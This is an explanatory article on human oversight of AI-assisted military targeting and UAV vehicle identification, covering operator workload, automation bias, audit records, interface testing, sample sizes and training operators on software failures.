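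Even if both sides agreed on the number of seconds, that would not fully settle the dispute. A 20-second approval might follow an hour's work by another analyst, or it might be the only review. An inspector would need to know what each person in the chain had examined. If nobody examined anything and 10% of nominations were wrong, 1,000 approvals would include about 100 errors.

Evidence on operators in Ukraine is weaker. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports one Ukrainian drone developer's opinion that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. To learn how workload affects operators in Ukraine, researchers would have to compare the same operators' accuracy in quiet and busy periods.

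In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated that said a Chinese ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The case came to light in September, and Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, citing CNN, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command had put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report.

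Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and stopped the operation. CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources, could not establish what the cargo really was. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

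These accounts do not attribute the analyst's mistake to a lack of time. Time did help the rescue, because preparing a boarding takes hours or days, which gave someone a chance to reread the report. The error may have been harder to spot because the chatbot's guess was formatted like any other report. A UAV report containing the words "military truck" should therefore be marked to show whether they came from the software, the operator or both.

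### Why armed forces want speed

The US military wants AI to speed up its decisions partly because it fears falling behind China and other rivals. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI Acceleration Strategy" to make AI available to about three million military and civilian staff. War on the Rocks accepts that armed forces must match an adversary's abilities, but argues that they should redesign human oversight to suit the new pace.

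Delay can do harm. If the village truck is carrying soldiers towards a friendly patrol, a correct report that arrives after ten minutes may be useless. A slow queue can also harm civilians, because it may delay a report that would have corrected an earlier mistake.

But speed is useful at some steps and risky at others. Suppose the operator spends 90 seconds of the four-minute look finding old frames and log entries. If software fetches them, the look takes two and a half minutes, and the operator can judge 192 vehicles in the shift instead of 120 without giving any of them less thought. The unit loses this benefit if it then raises the number of nominations to 600.

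The article also proposes using AI as a permanent critic of targeting recommendations. This might catch an out-of-date database entry, but settling the objections would take time, and the article acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time that the machine saves. If the AI challenged 30 of the 300 nominations and each objection took four minutes to settle, that would take two hours, a quarter of the shift. Operators might also come to treat the absence of an objection as clearance, which is the error that officials describe at Minab.

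### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The main US rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department reissued it in January 2023, and a buyer should check for later changes before quoting it in a contract.

The directive sets no minimum time per decision, and a fixed minimum would be a poor rule because some vehicles are easy to identify and others need a second pass of the aircraft. But a design can hardly allow judgement if the expected workload leaves too little time for it. An interface with a working "reject" button might satisfy the directive at 50 nominations a shift and fail it at 300, so a reviewer should ask for the expected number of nominations along with the design. Surveillance software that only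 labels vehicles for an analyst may fall outside a directive on weapon systems, even if someone later uses its labels to choose a target. The buyer can cover such software by writing the directive's requirement for judgement into the contract.

According to Gupta, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that AI outputs may inform the decisions that the law of war requires people to make, but must not replace human judgement in them. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony is an argument rather than a finding about any particular system, but the arithmetic supports it, because an operator can click "approve" 300 times in a shift long enough for only 120 proper reviews.

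### A record that someone made a judgement

"Approved, 18:42" shows only that someone pressed a button. For the village truck, an inspector would learn much more from a record containing:

- the time the nomination arrived, the time the operator opened it and the time of the answer
- the number of other nominations waiting at that moment
- the label, score and threshold on the screen, and the version of the software
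- the frames and other evidence the operator opened, with their dates
- the operator's own answer before seeing the label, if the design uses judge-first order
- a short reason tied to something visible, such as "no markings, crates of fruit in the back"
- the final answer, with "cannot tell", "not reviewed" and "time ran out" as separate entries

The dates deserve particular attention after Minab, because an operator can look carefully at a picture that is years old.

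The software can record most of this automatically, but the operator has to write the reason. At 20 seconds for each of 120 vehicles, that takes 40 minutes, enough for ten more looks. A unit could ask for reasons only on reports that others will act on and on a random sample of the rest. Rejecting a nomination should take no more effort than approving it. A busy operator has a reason to approve if only rejections require a written explanation.

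Some patterns are visible only across a whole shift's entries. If an operator takes about 15 seconds over every vehicle, clear or obscure, the inspector should ask what the operator did in that time. A long time doesn't prove care, since the operator may have left the frame open while answering chat messages. A very low rejection rate is a warning sign if other evidence shows that many of the software's nominations are wrong, but it is to be expected if the software is nearly always right.

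A good record also lets a unit learn from its mistakes. The article in War on the Rocks cites the 2021 review of a mistaken US strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators can do the same for a mislabelled truck only if the system has kept the frames and the label as the operator saw them. A later version of the software may label the same truck differently, so rerunning it can't reliably show what the operator saw.

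## How to test the interface and train the operators

A log from live missions records what operators opened, how long they took and what they answered. It seldom shows whether they were right, because the unit may never learn what the operator was looking at. Testers therefore need cases with known answers, in a setting where a mistake harms nobody.

### Three scores on the same cases

The tester first measures how well the operators and the software do, alone and together, on the same cases. Operators may remember cases they have already judged, so the tester divides the cases into two sets of equal difficulty. Half the operators judge set A alone and set B with the software, and the other half do the reverse.

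Suppose operators alone classify 75 trucks in 100 correctly, the software alone 90, and the two together 86. A supplier can truthfully advertise an 11-point improvement, even though the operators would have scored 90 by accepting every label. The human check therefore loses four correct answers in 100. The armed force may accept that loss if operators catch the most dangerous errors, but it should know the size of the loss before deciding. The tester also needs separate scores for daylight, dusk and partial cover.

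The unaided score also shows how many mistakes people make without wrong advice, which is rarely zero. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, a control group that saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the questions the AI got wrong than people who saw its suggestions. If operators mistake 20% of certain civilian trucks for military ones when working alone, and 45% when the software mislabels them, the wrong label accounts for 25 of those 45 percentage points.

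Testers should assess the operators without the system again at the end, because people can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which warnings reduced this effect among people who classified tissue samples with a biased AI and later without it.

### Planting wrong advice

Wrong-advice trials should copy the software's real mistakes, which should be in the supplier's test records. If testers swap labels at random, they will produce obvious errors, such as a bus labelled "military truck" in full daylight, and operators will catch those too easily. The trials should include civilian trucks labelled military, military trucks labelled civilian and military trucks with no mark.

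Operators also need to see some correct advice before they see errors, or they have no reason to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

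An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than a buyer would accept in service. Operators who see that many errors may become suspicious, and the test will then understate how readily they would follow wrong advice when it is rare. Each operator's first trial with wrong advice is the closest to real service, so testers should report its result separately.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out whether it helps for operators to make their own judgement before seeing the software's conclusion, the tester compares two versions of the interface that differ only in that order, with the same software output and the same mix of cases. If the new version also has larger video windows, the tester can't tell which change made the difference.

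*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) gives an example. In a simulation, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each mission, using software recommendations that were wrong 25% of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with one that showed how the software had reached its recommendation. The researchers varied which display came first, so that practice did not favour either. They also gave about half the students a statement of the software's confidence, so they could test whether the two features affected each other. A buyer testing two features together needs all four versions of the display (neither feature, each one alone, and both) and more operators.

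The test should use trained operators. In *AI Knows Best?*, participants recruited from an online panel over-relied on wrong advice more often than tutors did. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. Results from students may therefore exaggerate the danger of wrong labels, though a buyer can't assume they always will.

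The test should use the compressed, moving video that operators see in service, with the usual chat messages and time pressure. The base rate, meaning the share of trucks that are military, is harder to reproduce. If half the trucks in the test are military, operators will learn to expect military trucks, but at a realistic rate of 2%, a whole shift may include only a few. Testers can use one test with many military trucks to study how the system's labels affect operators, and a separate long watch at a realistic base rate to study what operators miss when little is happening on screen.

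### What to count

Most of the measures below are shares, and a share means little without its denominator, as the West Point figures showed.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | Switches to the wrong advice ÷ wrong-advice trials in which the first answer was right | Including trials in which the operator was already wrong |
| Correct advice rejected | Wrong first answers kept ÷ correct-advice trials in which the first answer was wrong | Including trials in which the operator already agreed |
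| Errors when the system is silent | Unmarked military vehicles missed ÷ all unmarked military vehicles | Having no unaided score for the same vehicles |
| Rate of requests | Cases in which the operator asked ÷ cases in which advice was available | Mixing easy cases with hard ones |
| Time per decision | Median time from opening the case to answering, with the spread | Counting time when the operator was doing something else |
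| Team against its better member | Team accuracy − the higher of the two solo accuracies | Comparing the team only with the operator |

The first two measures need an answer from the operator before the system shows its own, so they suit tests in which the operator judges first. The choice of denominator matters just as much for the second measure. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people rejected 41% of corrections, but these rejections made up only about 4% of all cases in which the advice was correct.

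When operators see the machine's conclusion before making their own judgement, testers have no first answer to compare with the final one. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compares how often people follow the AI when it is right with how often they follow it when it is wrong, which works whether the operator or the machine answers first. Testers can also calculate the anchoring index, or subtract the operators' unaided error rate on similar cases from their error rate with the machine, as in the example of the 45% and the 20%.

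### How many trials

Suppose the buyer wants to know whether operators follow 20% of wrong advice with one version of the interface and 10% with another. The usual formula for the number of wrong-advice trials with each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false finding to 5% on a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that four tests in five would detect a real difference of this size. With 10% and 20%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 196, so the test needs about 200 wrong-advice trials per version.

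If the software errs in 5% of cases, a tester needs about 4,000 ordinary cases to collect 200 errors for each version. At 120 properly examined cases a shift, that takes about 33 shifts. If the tester counts only trials in which the operator's first answer was right, and that happens 75% of the time, the test needs about 267 wrong-advice trials to get 200 that count.

Silent errors, in which the software leaves a military truck unmarked, are rarer. In the village with a 2% base rate, they occurred twice in every 1,000 trucks, so observing 200 of them would take 100,000 trucks. It is more practical to plant the errors in a simulator, where a session of 100 cases can include 20 with wrong advice.

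Ten operators with 20 trials each would then seem to be enough. They aren't, because one person's answers tend to be alike. An operator who trusts the labels will follow one wrong label after another, and the twentieth tells the tester less than the first did. The number of trials has to rise by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong-advice trials per operator and ρ measures how alike one operator's answers are. It is 0 if an operator's behaviour on one trial says nothing about the next, and 1 if each operator always does the same thing. The table assumes a ρ of 0.1 and different operators for each version.

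| Wrong-advice trials per operator | Total trials per version | Operators per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 5 | about 274 | about 55 |
| 20 | about 568 | about 28 |
| 40 | about 960 | about 24 |

Increasing the trials per operator from 20 to 40 reduces the number of operators needed by only about four, and on this assumption no number of trials could reduce it below about 20. Having every operator use both versions usually helps more, because each person's results on one version can be compared with their own results on the other. The images also need variety, because if all the operators see the same 20 wrong labels, two or three unusually misleading images of trucks can decide the result.

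### Why not plant errors in live operations

Planting errors during real missions is dangerous, although it would make the test completely realistic. A false "military truck" label could reach the chat log and then a unit that acts on it. Even if the tester corrects each label after a minute, the operator may already have passed it on. Operators who know that their own command sometimes feeds them false labels may also start to discount true ones.

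A unit can get most of the realism by replaying recorded missions on a training system that cannot send reports. It can also run a new version of the software during live missions, recording its labels without showing them to operators. This tests the software alone on current imagery, and the unit can use the errors it finds in the next simulator test.

### What operators say and what they do

A trust questionnaire is much cheaper than any of this, so buyers may be tempted to rely on one. The US Army's aeromedical laboratory tried to establish whether real operators trust an aid more when it is more accurate. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of 22 qualified operators of the Gray Eagle and Shadow UAVs in the Army's mission simulator. During a one-hour search mission, an identification aid reported the positions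 of enemy armoured vehicles, and the operator had to confirm or deny each report. The aid was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11.

Two standard trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups. (For one of them, the report gives a test statistic of 3.0 and a p-value of 0.77, which cannot both be right. A statistic of 0.30 would fit.) Some individual questions did show a difference, including one where operators with the better aid agreed more strongly that they believed the system rather than themselves when uncertain. But when enough questions are compared separately, some will differ by chance.

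Wilson and colleagues also report that the gap in trust was largest among the most tired operators, most of whom had already been on duty for 12 hours or more. But with two aids and three levels of fatigue, each combination had fewer than four people on average. This result is a reason to test operators late in a shift, but it is too weak to predict what they will do.

The study was also too small to answer its main question. The researchers planned for 34 operators because they assumed that trust in the aids would differ by a full standard deviation, but the difference they found was less than a fifth of that. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 operators per group. The team recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggested targets but did not report the figures, so readers cannot tell whether the two groups used the aids differently.

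Rogers and Khasawneh (2019), researchers at Clemson University, measured both trust and behaviour in *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*. Thirty students searched for red dots in simulated UAV video while answering questions from ground control, with an aid that signalled either 90% or 50% of the targets. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked, and they rated their trust every two minutes. The preliminary results cover only the condition with four UAVs. Students with the better aid trusted it more and found targets more successfully, while those with the poorer aid sensibly spent longer looking at the video itself.

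Trust and reliance therefore moved in the expected directions, but they were only moderately correlated. A correlation of 0.4, for example, would mean that trust ratings account for 16% of the variation in reliance. The researchers had also told students whether their UAVs had new or worn-out sensors, so the ratings may partly reflect that briefing.

Operators' trust in an aid can also recover after a failure while they continue to check it more closely. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students manage a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Their trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking, looking at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared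 with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. A trust questionnaire given late in the session would have missed much of the early failure's effect.

In the study of 131 students, the fuller display raised trust and people accepted more of the correct recommendations, but they did not reject more of the wrong ones. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people who reported more trust monitored the automation less effectively. A trust questionnaire can help explain why operators behave as they do, but a buyer should not accept a high score as evidence that the interface is safe.

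### Training on failures

The early failure in Manzey and colleagues' experiment also made students less likely to follow wrong advice. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 9 of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one.

A warning alone did much less in a smaller experiment with the same kind of task. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, told all 24 students in training that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of ten faults during training. In the test, 80% of those who had only heard the warning missed the first unreported fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had also experienced failures. For the next unreported fault, the miss rates were 22.2% and 18.2%, so a single failure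 during the test seems to have had about the same effect on the warned group as failures in training had on the other. With about ten people in each group, these percentages are rough.

The training had no effect on whether students followed a wrong diagnosis. About 74% did, split almost evenly between the two groups. An operator who has learnt that the software can overlook a truck may therefore still accept a wrong label. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function, which for UAV software means wrong labels, unmarked vehicles and perhaps a frozen analysis.

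General instruction about AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which doctors could consult a chatbot about fictitious patients. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. Those who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the course helped.

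*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review Manzey co-wrote, is more pessimistic and says automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The later experiment doesn't quite contradict this, because two students still followed the second wrong diagnosis. Exposure to failures seems to reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

Little is known about how long the benefit lasts. The longest sessions in the 2012 experiment ran for about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months or years in real work. None of the students followed the system's second failure, a wrong diagnosis, when it came after five correct ones, but two of 22 did when it came after 20. The difference could mean that the lesson was starting to fade, or it could be chance. A unit that adopts this training should repeat the wrong-advice trials with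 different trucks after perhaps one month and six months, and use the results to schedule refresher training.

The students' instruments always showed clearly that the diagnosis was wrong, an advantage UAV operators often lack. Even so, 5 of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, and 4 of those 5 could not correctly recall what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In training, an instructor can ask the operator what was written on the truck's door before revealing the answer, to test whether the operator took in the frame as well as opened it. The course should also include cases in which the software correctly contradicts the operator, because training only on its failures could teach people to ignore it.

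### Signs to watch in service

A careful operator can approve nearly 100% of nominations if the software is very accurate, or if someone has raised the threshold so that only strong matches reach the operator. Suppose an operator approves 995 of 1,000 nominations in a month. That rate could come from careful work if only three of the 1,000 were wrong, but if 50 were wrong, the operator approved at least 45 of them.

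To tell these apart, the unit can have a second analyst judge a random sample of approved nominations without seeing the label, using later imagery where possible. The sample has to be large, because finding no errors in 60 cases is still compatible with an error rate of about 5%.

Decision times can also shrink for harmless reasons. Operators learn where to look, and an upgrade may retrieve the old frames for them. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students gradually dropped checks that were useful but unnecessary, while still making more than 90% of the necessary ones. With the fuller display in the uncrewed-vehicle study, students made correct decisions faster and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

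Average time is therefore less informative than whether operators slow down when the evidence conflicts with the label. Students who caught the aid's first wrong diagnosis had spent much longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while those who missed it had not slowed down. A supervisor can check whether an operator spent longer on trucks that later proved to be mislabelled than on the others. If not, the shorter times are probably a problem.

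Operators may stop asking for advice because they have become overconfident or because a few bad answers have put them off. They may also have learnt to recognise the local trucks, or the unit may have moved to an area with easier cases. The best check is their accuracy on the random sample of trucks for which the system holds back its label. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* considers whether people can lose skill through AI help without noticing, so operators' own assurances are not enough. If their unaided accuracy has held up, they probably need less advice than before. If it has fallen, the supervisor should check whether the last update moved the request button, and the operators need practice without the software.
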